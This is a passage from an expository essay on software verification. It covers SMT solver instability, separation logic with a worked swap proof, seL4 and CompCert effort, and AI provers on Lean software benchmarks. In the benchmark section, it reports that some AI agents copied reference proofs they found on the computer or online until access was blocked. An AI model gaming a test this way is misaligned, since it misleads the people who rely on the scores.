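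This makes the formulas much smaller. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024) report in their later paper, *Verus*, that the tool verifies code 3 to 61 times faster than comparable tools. Verus also uses fewer triggers than Dafny, which means more work for the programmer on small projects but fewer timeouts on large ones. According to *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, Verus's rules about ownership and fixed-size integers make its syntax stricter and wordier than Dafny's. Verus needs further methods, related to separation logic, for raw pointers and for threads that share memory.

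### When the solver gives up

If a proof in Lean fails, the user can usually look at the goal that remains. A solver may return only "unknown" or run until it reaches its limit. In either case, the code or the contract may be wrong, an invariant may be missing, or the formula may be true and the solver may have searched in the wrong place. The LessWrong essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that when a solver never finishes, users can't tell what the failure is evidence of. The essay gives this as a major reason why several companies combining AI with formal methods in 2025 used almost no SMT solving.

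The way the solver fails is a clue to what went wrong. If it quickly returns "unknown", it probably lacks a fact, and the programmer can add an assertion that supplies an intermediate step or contains an expression that matches a trigger. If the solver times out, it has probably spent its time on irrelevant facts, and the programmer can hide the definitions that the proof doesn't need.

Finding the right definition to hide can be very hard. *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, describes a Verus proof that trivial changes could break, in a file with six function definitions that imported 27 other Rust packages. The cause was an unrelated function in one of those packages. Their tool found it by comparing a version of the query that succeeded with an equivalent version that failed, and looking for "for all" statements that the solver had used much more or much less in the failed version.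 The tool repaired 70 percent of 615 unreliable queries from 12 projects in Dafny, F* and Verus, usually by changing how the solver handled a single statement.

*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) measured how much solving time changes when the assertions in a query are reordered, which doesn't affect their meaning. Some queries took nearly sixteen minutes in their original order and almost no time in another. Queries that took longer on average also tended to vary more, even relative to that average. The queries came from other kinds of software analysis and from a solver competition, so the results may not carry over exactly to Dafny, F* or Verus.

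It's not clear how long programmers will need this skill. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78 percent of the instability in existing sets of verification queries to irrelevant facts, which a tool can partly filter out. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that the instability users see today often comes from fixable engineering problems rather than a fundamental limit on solvers. If they are right, better solvers would make much of this skill obsolete, but someone would still have to find the invariants.

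Programmers can also prevent proof failures by writing code and contracts in a form that the solver handles well. One Verus expert whom Jain and colleagues observed spent most of a session trying to prove a simple property of parts of a list. The expert then rewrote the invariant as a "for all" statement about individual elements, and the proof worked immediately. An F* expert gave the specification the same structure as the code, because this generally makes the proof easier. Dividing a function into smaller ones also helps, though Lattuada and colleagues complain that earlier tools often forced developers to make the pieces unnaturally small.

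### What it costs to learn and to use

Small problems can take experts a surprisingly long time. Jain and colleagues recorded eight people at Microsoft Research, four using F* and four using Verus, most of whom design or maintain the language they used. Binary search took the F* users 45 minutes on average and the Verus users 12. The F* users had to write and verify the code, while the Verus users received working code and only had to verify it, so the difference doesn't show that Verus is easier. Three sessions, all on other problems, ended without a finished solution.

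The experts who ran the verifier most frequently had the least success. In Verus, their five sessions had a success rate of 60 percent, while the other three sessions all succeeded. The more successful experts tended to write more of the specification early and to keep the number of open errors low. One of them wrote the contract first, then added `assume(false)`, which makes the tool accept everything after it, and then worked through the invariants and assertions. With so few sessions, it's hard to say whether these habits caused the success. People may also run the verifier more often because they are already stuck.

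Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025) surveyed 31 users of Dafny and similar languages in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* About 65 percent had trouble designing a proof strategy that the tool would accept. In answer to an open question about other difficulties, respondents most often mentioned slow tools and poor error messages. Surprisingly, most did not report a problem with finding loop invariants, which are central to the method. But 18 of the 31 had three years of experience or less, and some of them may have verified only textbook loops.

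*A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017) calls Dafny easy to learn. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) describes a university course that teachers rebuilt around the language. After the change, more students stayed on the course and they rated it more highly, but they found Dafny hard to learn and use. Their teachers thought many of the difficulties came from the tool rather than the logic.

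The other main burden is writing annotations such as invariants and assertions. In their work on dafny-annotator, a tool that uses a language model to write these annotations, Dafny's researchers removed every annotation from 326 human-written programs. Dafny could still verify 243 of them, about three quarters, so the solver had not needed the annotations in those programs.

The researchers tested dafny-annotator on the remaining 83 programs. In each round, the language model suggests five annotations without saying where they belong. The tool tries each one in every possible place and keeps the first that Dafny can prove. A bad suggestion only wastes time, because a wrong invariant fails Dafny's check. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the tool verified 15.7 percent of the 83 programs. Training the model on human-written and AI-generated Dafny programs raised this to 50.6 percent. The AI-generated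 programs cost about $10 to produce. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports 86 percent on DafnyBench, the collection from which the 83 programs came, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now an old model. The two results aren't directly comparable because the test sets differ.

Large systems need much more annotation than these short programs. The Verus case studies in Lattuada and colleagues' 2024 paper, which include a memory allocator and a storage system, contain 6,100 lines of executable code and 31,000 lines of proof, about five lines of proof per line of code. So even with a solver, someone still has to write a lot of proof. The ratio is about eight to one in CompCert, where the proofs don't rely on an SMT solver, but a compiler and a memory allocator are too different for a fair comparison.

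## Verifying memory, concurrency and machine code: separation logic

Verus can mostly leave memory out of its formulas because Rust's compiler prevents most sharing. Programmers write most operating systems in C, whose compilers don't check for this. A C program can store the address of a memory cell in a variable, called a pointer, and two pointers can hold the same address. Suppose x and y are pointers, the cell at y contains 3, and the program writes 4 to the cell at x. If the addresses differ, the cell at y still contains 3. If they are the same, it now contains 4, although the line that changed it doesn't mention y.

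The assignment rule for weakest preconditions fails here. The postcondition "the cell at y contains 3" doesn't mention x, so the rule's substitution would leave it unchanged, as if the write couldn't affect that cell.

One fix is to add the assumption x ≠ y, but ten pointers would need 45 such assumptions, and linked structures need more complicated ones. Reynolds's *Separation Logic* (2002) gives the example of a short loop that reverses a linked list. The loop's invariant must state that no cell is reachable from both the reversed part and the remaining part. If the program has another list that the loop should not change, the invariant must also state that this list shares no cells with either part.

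### The frame rule

John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to build this separateness into the assertions. The assertion x ↦ v describes a memory with exactly one cell, at address x, containing v. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q means that the memory consists of two parts with no cell in common, with P true of one and Q true of the other. So x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 7 describes two cells and implies that x ≠ y. The assertion x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 3 is always false, because one cell can't be in both parts.

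In separation logic, a triple {P} C {Q} also guarantees that C uses only the memory cells that P describes and those that C itself allocates. A proof therefore rules out errors such as reading memory that the program has already freed.

The rule for writing to memory covers a single cell: {x ↦ −} [x] := v {x ↦ v}. Here [x] is the cell at address x, and the dash means that it may contain anything. The frame rule extends such small facts to larger memories:

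From {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C changes no variable in R.

R is called the frame. The rule is sound because C runs safely with only the cells in P, so it never touches the cells in R. R could then become false only if C changed a variable that R mentions, which the condition forbids. With an ordinary "and" in place of ∗, the rule would fail on the example above, because x and y could be the same address.

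### Swapping two cells

The following program swaps the contents of two cells, which initially hold 3 and 7. Each line in braces is an assertion about the state at that point.

```text
{x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 7}
t := [x];
{(x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 7) ∧ t = 3}
u := [y];
{(x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 7) ∧ t = 3 ∧ u = 7}
[x] := u;
{(x ↦ 7 ∗ y ↦ 7) ∧ t = 3 ∧ u = 7}
[y] := t;
{x ↦ 7 ∗ y ↦ 3}
```

Each line of the program needs one rule about one cell, plus a frame:

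1. Reading the first cell gives {x ↦ 3} t := [x] {x ↦ 3 ∧ t = 3}. The frame is y ↦ 7, which doesn't mention t.
2. Reading the second cell gives {y ↦ 7} u := [y] {y ↦ 7 ∧ u = 7}. The frame is x ↦ 3 ∧ t = 3, which doesn't mention u.
3. Writing to the first cell gives {x ↦ 3} [x] := u {x ↦ u}. The frame is y ↦ 7 ∧ t = 3 ∧ u = 7. Since u is 7, x ↦ u is the same as x ↦ 7. The frame rule also guarantees that the write leaves the cell at y alone.
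4. Writing to the second cell gives {y ↦ 7} [y] := t {y ↦ t}. The frame is x ↦ 7 ∧ t = 3, so the cell at y now contains 3.

If the program also has a long list elsewhere in memory, the prover can add the list as a frame to both the precondition and the postcondition in the finished proof, without examining the swap again. In a large program, each function's specification can likewise describe only the cells that the function uses.

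### Threads, ownership and ghost state

The same idea works for threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. If neither thread changes a variable the other uses, and {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} are both true, then {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂} is also true, where ∥ means running both at once. The prover can then consider each thread alone.

But most threads do communicate. O'Hearn's 2019 survey, also called *Separation Logic*, describes a thread that allocates a cell and puts its address, x, in a buffer. A second thread takes the address out and frees the cell. Before the handover, x ↦ − holds for the first thread. Afterwards, only `emp` ("no memory") holds for it, even though the cell may still exist. In concurrent separation logic, x ↦ − therefore means that a thread owns the cell, or has the right to use it. After the handover, we can no longer prove that the first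 thread can safely write to x, which is correct because the second thread may have freed the cell. O'Hearn tried in 2001 and 2002 to prove that the rules for such transfers never lead to a false conclusion, and Stephen Brookes proved it in 2004.

Sometimes both threads need the same cell. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter at address c, which starts at 0, and a lock lets only one thread use the counter at a time. To prove that the counter ends at 2, the prover first gives the lock an invariant, an assertion that is true whenever no thread holds the lock. A thread that takes the lock also takes ownership of the memory the invariant describes, and must make the invariant true again before releasing the lock.

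The invariant "c ↦ n for some n" is enough to show that the threads use the counter safely, but it does not determine the counter's final value. The prover therefore adds two ghost variables, a and b, which record how much each thread has added so far. They exist only in the proof, like the ghost code in Verus. The invariant becomes c ↦ a + b. The first thread owns half of a, and the invariant owns the other half. Changing a requires both halves, so only the first thread can change it, and only while it holds the lock. The same applies to the second thread and b. Each thread finishes with its own variable equal to 1, so the counter contains 2.

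Iris, a framework for such proofs in Rocq, generalizes this trick. In *The Essence of Higher-Order Concurrent Separation Logic*, Krebbers, Jung and colleagues describe earlier work on Iris as an attempt to reduce a growing collection of complicated logics to invariants and partial commutative monoids. A partial commutative monoid is a set of pieces that can be combined in any order and grouping, though some pairs can't combine. For example, two halves of a ghost variable combine only if they agree on its value, and two claims to own the whole of one cell never combine. Anyone who has studied algebra would find these objects familiar. An Iris user can choose a monoid to suit the algorithm, much as a Mathlib contributor chooses a definition.

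### Interactive and automated tools

The Rocq package *coq-iris* contains the Iris logic, a set of tactics for it, and a program logic for which the user supplies the programming language. According to *An Iris Instance for Verifying CompCert C Programs* (Mansky and Du, 2024), most users have chosen small core languages. Mansky and Du instead connected Iris to CompCert's definition of C, so their proofs apply to the same version of C that this verified compiler translates.

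The Verified Software Toolchain (VST), also in Rocq, was designed for C and CompCert. Mansky (2023), in *Integrating Iris into the Verified Software Toolchain, and vice versa*, notes that Iris, unlike VST, lets the prover forget about a memory cell, which suits languages that reclaim unused memory automatically. In C, the programmer has to free memory, so forgetting a cell in the proof could hide a failure to free it.

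Other tools automate more of the proof. With VeriFast, the programmer writes contracts and invariants. The tool steps through the code and updates the assertions about memory, while an SMT solver handles everything else. O'Hearn reports that people have used VeriFast on C device drivers. Viper offers similar reasoning in an intermediate language, and other tools translate Rust, Go or Python programs into that language.

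Infer, which Facebook uses, doesn't need annotations. If a function writes to the cell at x, Infer works out that the precondition must include x ↦ −. It can check a proposed change to a codebase of millions of lines in under ten minutes, but it proves only fairly weak properties, such as the absence of null-pointer errors. People can therefore benefit from separation logic without knowing it, but they need to know it if they want to prove that a program does what it should.

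### Modelling C and the processor

Verifying a C program in Rocq requires a definition of how C evaluates expressions. Without one, the C expression 1 + 1 has no meaning in Rocq, whereas 1 + 1 in Mathlib is already a number. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) calls C the object language in this case and the logic used to describe it the metalanguage.

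The usual definition is an operational semantics, a set of rules for how each instruction changes the state of the machine. Take the instruction [x] := v. If x is the address of an allocated cell, the next state has v in that cell and is otherwise the same. If x is not such an address, the program aborts. Researchers can then prove the rules of separation logic as theorems about the semantics instead of assuming them.

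Real languages are messier than this. The C standard leaves some things open, including the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression. Leroy's team had to settle such questions for CompCert, whose definition of the source language takes 1,100 lines. The definition treats memory as separate blocks, and a pointer as a block and a position inside it. A program that reads past the end of an array "goes wrong", and the compiler's theorem does not cover it.

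*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel. It defines C's memory differently, as a function from addresses to bytes, with no record of which bytes are integers and which are pointers. A kernel needs this low-level view because it reuses the same memory for different kinds of object. The team also defined how C lays out each type of data in bytes, and from these definitions proved rules that are more convenient to use. To keep the proof manageable, the kernel's programmers avoided some features of C, including `goto` and calls through function pointers.

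The kernel also gives instructions directly to the processor, so the team had to model the processor too. The model includes the ARM interrupt controller's ability to block interrupts. It leaves out the processor's caches, and the team relied on ordinary tests for the code that manages them. Where the team didn't know or didn't want to assume what a device does, the model allows any change to that device's state. It also allows user programs to do anything to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

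Any mistake in these models falls in the world-spec gap. John Regehr's tool Csmith tests compilers on randomly generated C programs, and in 2011 he reported that it had found 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that CompCert's bugs were in the hardware model and in the then-unverified step that translated C into the verified compiler's input. Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the verified part in six years of processor time. This is good evidence that the proof worked and that the remaining errors were in its assumptions.

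### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. Its designers proved in Isabelle that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. A more detailed design picks one by priority, and the C code implements this with arrays and linked lists. The team proved that the design is a refinement of the specification, meaning that everything it can do is something the specification permits, and then that the C code is a refinement of the design.

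The table shows the effort that went into five verified systems, all verified before AI could write the proofs. The figures come from Klein and colleagues, Leroy, and O'Hearn.

| System | Program | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 20 person-years |
| CompCert compiler | included in the proof figure | 42,000 lines of Coq | 3 person-years |
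| Modules of the μC/OS-II kernel | 1,300 lines of C | 216,000 lines of Coq | 5.5 person-years |
| FSCQ file system | included in the proof figure | 31,000 lines of Coq | several person-years |
| HMAC authentication code, with VST | 134 lines of C | 2,832 lines of Coq | not given |

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, while its proof took 20. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that the proof took half a person-day for each line of C.

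Most of this effort went into invariants. The kernel keeps its threads in linked lists, and the team had to prove that no pointer write in the kernel damages these lists. The frame rule addresses this problem, but the main proof used ordinary Hoare logic. It's unclear how much effort separation logic would have saved. The μC/OS-II team used it and still needed about 166 lines of proof per line of C, though this count includes a framework that took four of the 5.5 person-years. After the first module, the remaining code, roughly 900 lines of C, took only six months.

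Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why CompCert took so much less work than seL4. A correct compiler is easy to specify, because the output program must behave like the input program, whereas specifying a correct kernel takes thousands of lines. A compiler also works in a series of independent passes that can be proved correct separately, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

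The proof revealed 144 defects in the kernel's C code. Students' projects and an attempt to adapt the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 others before the proof began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typos, misreadings of the design or incomplete updates. For example, ARM's interrupt controller returns 0xFF when there is no interrupt, but one line of the kernel compared the result with NULL.

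Later changes to the kernel required very different amounts of effort. One new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another new feature changed less than 5 percent of the code but violated assumptions throughout the kernel, and verifying it took about a year of work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes further proofs that the kernel enforces access controls and that the compiled code matches the C. With the second proof, the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

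CompCert also took a long time to reach its most demanding users. Leroy's team first released it in 2008, and it qualified for use on an onboard computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft in March 2026. According to CompCert's website, this was the first time that developers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler towards certification.

AI has removed some of this effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an AI agent that wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in four days. A comparable proof had taken the essay's author several months by hand.

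### Attacking a verified helicopter

Together, seL4 and CompCert led DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund HACMS, a programme that tested whether verified software could withstand attackers. At the start, professional hackers had six weeks to examine an ordinary quadcopter and its source code. They took control of the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new language that prevents memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The hackers got another six weeks with full access to the code and failed to break in. This result is only weak evidence about the proofs in particular, because the original quadcopter had almost no security and the researchers added authentication as well as verifying the code.

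The second round was a better test. The researchers used seL4 to separate the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions, and put Linux and an unverified camera application in one. Boeing did the same with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. This time the hackers started with full administrator access to the Linux partition. They could destroy the camera application, but they couldn't escape the partition or interfere with the flight, even when they attacked the quadcopter in the air.

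The tests excluded physical attacks, and the programme assumed correct hardware. But the tests showed that engineers can get much of the benefit of verification without verifying everything, by building on a verified kernel.

### The skills involved

This kind of verification takes at least four skills. People need operational semantics to define what programs mean and program logics to prove things about them. They need to know how compilers, kernels and processors work to tell whether a model is accurate and why an invariant should be true. They also need proof engineering, which means organizing a very large proof so that several people can write it and keep it working for years.

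Proof engineering is the skill closest to work on Mathlib. Both involve hundreds of thousands of lines in a proof assistant, reusable lemmas, and changes that break proofs far away. Someone who has reorganized part of Mathlib would probably recognize most of the problems seL4's team had when adding features.

The definitions are very different, however. Mathlib can define 3 − 5 as 0 for convenience, but someone who verifies C code for an ARM processor has to accept what C and the processor do. seL4's team had some freedom because it was designing the kernel at the same time as the proof. It made about 500 changes to the two upper levels during the first stage of the proof, roughly half to fix bugs and the rest to make verification easier. Fisher and colleagues recommend developing code and proof together, and advise against trying to verify existing code.

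One person doesn't need all four skills. seL4's operating-system developers wrote their design in Haskell, an ordinary programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle for the proof specialists. Klein and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because the developers would have found it hard to learn to write the design directly in Isabelle.

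## Whether skill in one craft carries over to the other

Lean checks a proof about prime numbers and a proof about a compiler with the same kernel. This suggests a simple argument that people who formalize mathematics can also verify software:

1. In a proof assistant, the claim that a program is correct is a theorem in the same logic as the theorems in Mathlib.
2. Skill at proving theorems doesn't depend on what the theorems are about.
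3. Therefore, people who are good at formalizing mathematics would also be good at verifying software.

If the argument is right, a provable-safety project that needs verified software could hire from among Mathlib's hundreds of contributors.

The first premise is largely true. For example, Lean's developers report that an AI converted the C compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The theorem covers all possible data, much as a theorem in number theory can cover all whole numbers. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that nobody has to cross into "the math world" to formalize a system in Lean, because Lean is a programming language whose compiler also checks proofs. The premise is less true of Dafny and Verus, whose users mostly write contracts and invariants and leave the proof to a solver.

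The second premise is more doubtful. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem, from a course on compiler verification, that relates two definitions of running a program. The first definition goes straight from the initial state to the final state. The second proceeds in small steps, each of which produces a new state and the part of the program still to be run. According to the theorem, if the first definition takes program c from state s to state s′, then some number of small steps takes c and s to SKIP, the program that does nothing, and s′.

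The natural proof is by induction on the first kind of execution. Suppose c consists of c₁ followed by c₂. By induction, small steps take c₁ to SKIP when it runs alone. But here c₂ is waiting to run afterwards, so the proof needs a lemma that c₁ can still take the same steps. A Mathlib contributor would recognize the induction and could probably find the lemma, but would first have to learn several definitions specific to this project. Software projects have many such definitions.

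### How AI provers do on software

The only large tests of the second premise use AI provers. Xin and colleagues collected 500 theorems from 23 Lean repositories on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits, leaving out any that Lean's automatic tactics can prove alone. They withheld the existing proofs from the provers.

Each model tried to prove the theorems under two conditions. In the curated condition, it received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof depends on, without the lemmas' proofs. In the full-repository condition, it also received as much of the rest of the repository as would fit, so it had to work out which parts were useful. The models had eight attempts at each theorem.

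| Model | Curated | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Goedel-Prover-V2 specializes in Lean proofs, and the other three are general-purpose models. Xin and colleagues conclude that provers tuned for Mathlib-style mathematics transfer poorly to software. This looks like strong evidence against the second premise, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't isolate the cause. Goedel-Prover-V2 is much smaller than the other models, and it didn't get the three rounds of repair they were allowed after each failed attempt. GPT-5.2 also did badly, although it isn't a mathematics specialist.

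The evidence about definitions is more convincing. The average theorem in VeriSoftBench depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its own project. The average is zero in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a university mathematics competition. Long chains of definitions, each building on the one before, seem to be especially hard. With curated context, Gemini solved 38 percent of tasks whose longest chain had one to three links, 26 percent with four to six, and 21 percent with seven or more. All three figures are below Gemini's overall 41 percent, so they must leave out some tasks or come from different runs. However, the full analysis also shows a moderate correlation, about 0.36, between longer chains and failure.

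Gemini also solved 48 percent of tasks from the 21 smaller repositories but only 18 percent from the two largest, again with curated context. The curated material was only slightly longer for the large repositories, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference.

Another specialist, Aristotle, did much better than Goedel-Prover. Its developer, Harmonic, is known for results on mathematical olympiad problems. On a subset of 100 tasks, Aristotle solved 69 and Gemini solved 65. Both could also see the lemmas that come before the theorem in its file, which made the tasks easier. Without those lemmas, Gemini solved only 41. The four-task difference is too small to show that Aristotle is better, but the scores show that a prover known for mathematics can keep up with a strong general-purpose model on software tasks.

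Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle scored 96.8 percent on Verina, a set of 189 smaller programming problems. Aristotle also found errors in the benchmark, including a faulty postcondition for a function that picks the k most frequent integers in a list. It's unclear how much of this ability came from training on mathematics, since Harmonic may have trained Aristotle on code as well.

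By October 2026, ordinary coding agents had overtaken these results. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gave the same 100 tasks to Claude Code and Codex without tools made for Lean retrieval. They solved between 93 and 100, depending on the model and its effort setting. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100. In Lwin's framework, which adds search tools and an independent review of each proof, the same model also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, at an average cost of $4.72.

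So at least one general-purpose model now gets a perfect score on a test of each craft. But the agents may have seen some of the software proofs in training, because the repositories are public. In early trials, some agents found the reference proofs on the computer or online and copied them, until Lwin blocked access to them. Lwin also didn't test the other 400 tasks, which include nearly all of those from the two largest repositories.

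Tools built for mathematics may not help much with software. Numina-Lean-Agent, a system for formal mathematics, solved 86 of the 100 tasks using the model Claude Fable 5. The same model solved 96 in plain Claude Code, at less than a tenth of the cost. However, Numina-Lean-Agent had one long attempt at each task and Claude Code had up to eight shorter ones, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

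### From single theorems to whole repositories

Proving a theorem that someone else has stated is only part of verifying software. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 multi-file Lean projects. The agents had to write all the missing functions and prove that those functions meet 2,705 specifications across the projects. Most of the projects came from Python libraries, and the rest from verified software in Dafny, Verus and Rocq.

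GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, proved 87 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects within the 90-minute limit for each. Newer models would probably complete more, so the reasons for failure will stay relevant longer than the score. Ye and colleagues conclude that the agents were already good at individual proofs but weak at organizing a whole repository.

One example in Vero is a ledger of bank accounts, with a specification that a new account must have a balance of zero. To prove specifications like this, an agent may first need to prove that the ledger never contains two entries for the same account. Every function that changes the ledger has to preserve this invariant. Agents often failed on a group of specifications that depended on the same few missing invariants.

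In the 82 runs that completed a project, about 70 percent of the proof text was in helper lemmas, and in 80 of those runs at least one lemma served several specifications. Writing reusable lemmas is similar to writing an API for a Mathlib definition, so someone who has built part of Mathlib would probably be good at it. Finding an invariant of a changing ledger is less familiar, because a mathematical library has few objects that change over time.

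The agents that wrote their own code could also replace a reference algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one, an option that mathematicians usually lack. Agents did this in five runs and proved all 250 specifications. The same agents had proved only 201 with the reference algorithms. A mathematician can choose a convenient definition, but doesn't normally have to worry about whether it will make anything slower for a user.

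Neither benchmark tests much of what makes systems software hard to verify. Vero has almost no concurrent programs, because they were difficult to translate into Lean projects of moderate size.

### Why Lean scored lowest on vericoding

Another benchmark seemed to show directly that mathematical training doesn't help with software. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested nine language models on writing code with proofs from formal specifications in three languages. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did worst in Lean mainly because they had trained on Lean proofs about mathematics and had seen little code verification.

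The comparison can't establish this, partly because the tasks differed between languages. The Lean set includes 603 tasks that use Hoare triples and mvcgen, a Lean feature that was then very new, and the models solved 7.6 percent of them. Without these tasks, the Lean score rises to about 33 percent. Some groups of tasks exist in all three languages. On one group of 172, the scores were 96 percent in Dafny, 78 percent in Verus and 44 percent in Lean. The order is the same as on the full set, but Lean scored nearly half as high as Dafny instead of a third as high. On another group, which has 62 tasks about arithmetic on very large numbers, Lean scored 13 percent and Verus 5 percent.

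The conditions also differed between the languages. The prompts for Dafny and Verus included sample syntax. A person writing Lean sees the remaining goal after each tactic, but on most tasks the models had only five attempts and saw error messages between attempts. The models also had to write more of the proof themselves in Lean. AI had translated many of the specifications from one language to another. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent poorly translated.

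A later paper, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks. With the original method and no reasoning before its answers, the model solved 24.6 percent. When it could reason, see its earlier attempts and search Mathlib, it solved 60.3 percent with ten model calls per task and 95.0 percent with fifty. The model's training was the same in each case, so a shortage of code verification in its training can't explain most of the failures in the first test.

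Mathlib may have contributed to the improvement. With ten calls, GPT-5.4 made about five library searches for each solution it submitted, which suggests that knowing how to find lemmas is also useful for verifying programs. But Yao changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the searches helped.

No equally recent study compares all three languages. On the easier task of adding missing annotations to Dafny programs, *AxDafny* (2026) reports that an AI system of the same name succeeded on 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench.

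These benchmarks are evidence about AI provers, and it would be a mistake to draw the same conclusions about people. A language model's training usually covers number theory, compilers and processor manuals, while a number theorist may never have read about compilers or processors. Nobody seems to have given experienced Mathlib contributors and experienced software verifiers the same unfamiliar tasks from both crafts, so the best evidence about people so far comes from projects that needed both kinds of expertise.

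### SampCert: privacy software that needs Fourier analysis

SampCert is a Lean library for differential privacy, a method that protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics. If 130 patients at a hospital have a disease, for example, the hospital might publish 128 or 133, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The guarantee depends on the noise having exactly the right distribution, and attackers have broken the privacy of such systems by exploiting rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic.

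SampCert includes a program that draws noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a version of the bell curve for whole numbers. With centre μ and width σ, the probability of each whole number n is proportional to exp(−(n − μ)²/2σ²). Proving that the noise protects privacy requires comparing the distribution with and without one person's data. This comparison can produce a sum of these exponential terms with μ between two whole numbers, and the proof needs an upper bound on that sum.

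The Poisson summation formula, a result from Fourier analysis, provides one. It turns the sum into

Σₙ exp(−(n − μ)²/2σ²) = σ√(2π) · Σₖ exp(−2π²σ²k²) · cos(2πkμ),

where n and k run over all whole numbers. Every factor on the right is positive except the cosine, which is at most 1. The sum is therefore largest when every cosine equals 1, which happens when μ is a whole number. A programmer could test the sampler for years without needing this fact, but a privacy proof may depend on it.

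De Moura (2025), in *Verified Collaboration*, states that "SampCert would not exist without Mathlib" and mentions number theory and topology as well as Fourier analysis. Mathlib already contained the Poisson summation formula. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses its samplers in a commercial privacy service. The samplers run about twice as fast as an earlier implementation because the proofs let the team optimize aggressively without introducing errors.

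SampCert also required skills that people don't learn from working with Mathlib. The team wrote its own tool to extract the program from Lean, so the deployed code doesn't pass through Lean's compiler. Anyone who relies on the guarantee has to trust that tool. SampCert is good evidence that mathematical libraries help with software verification, but it doesn't show that a mathematician could have done the whole job.

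### Connecting Rust code to polynomials

Verifying cryptographic software takes a similar combination of skills. The Ethereum Foundation funds a project to verify zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short proof that they ran it correctly. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes Runtime Verification's part in this work. The company's engineers translate Rust code into Lean with either Aeneas or Hax, then prove that the result matches a definition in ArkLib or CompPoly, two libraries of formal mathematics.

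One of the verified functions performs a step called folding, which roughly halves the degree of a polynomial. For example, in 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³, the even powers give 3 + 2y, where y stands for x², and the odd powers give 5 + 4y after dividing by x. To fold the polynomial, the program multiplies the odd part by a random number and adds the even part. If the random number is 2, the result is 13 + 10y. An error in this step could invalidate every proof the virtual machine produces.

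ArkLib defines folding for abstract polynomials, and a mathematician would find that part familiar. The Rust code works with machine integers, so the engineers also had to prove that 13 of its operations never overflow. Some of the code works with remainders after division by 2³¹ − 1. A proof about abstract remainders would not cover overflow, but the sum of two such remainders can be as large as 2³² − 4, which only just fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer, and their product can need 62 bits.

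Much of the work was ordinary software engineering. The translation tools and mathematical libraries required different versions of Lean, and the engineers couldn't use them together until the maintainers agreed on one. Aeneas couldn't translate some of the original Rust, so the engineers rewrote the mathematical core of those functions in simpler Rust and verified that instead. Runtime Verification considers the two versions equivalent, but the Lean proof applies only to the simpler one, so someone still has to judge whether they match.

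The company sells this service, so its account may be optimistic. Even so, it estimates that a typical first project would take two verification engineers four to eight weeks and cover a single function or a small module.

### Cedar and curve25519-dalek

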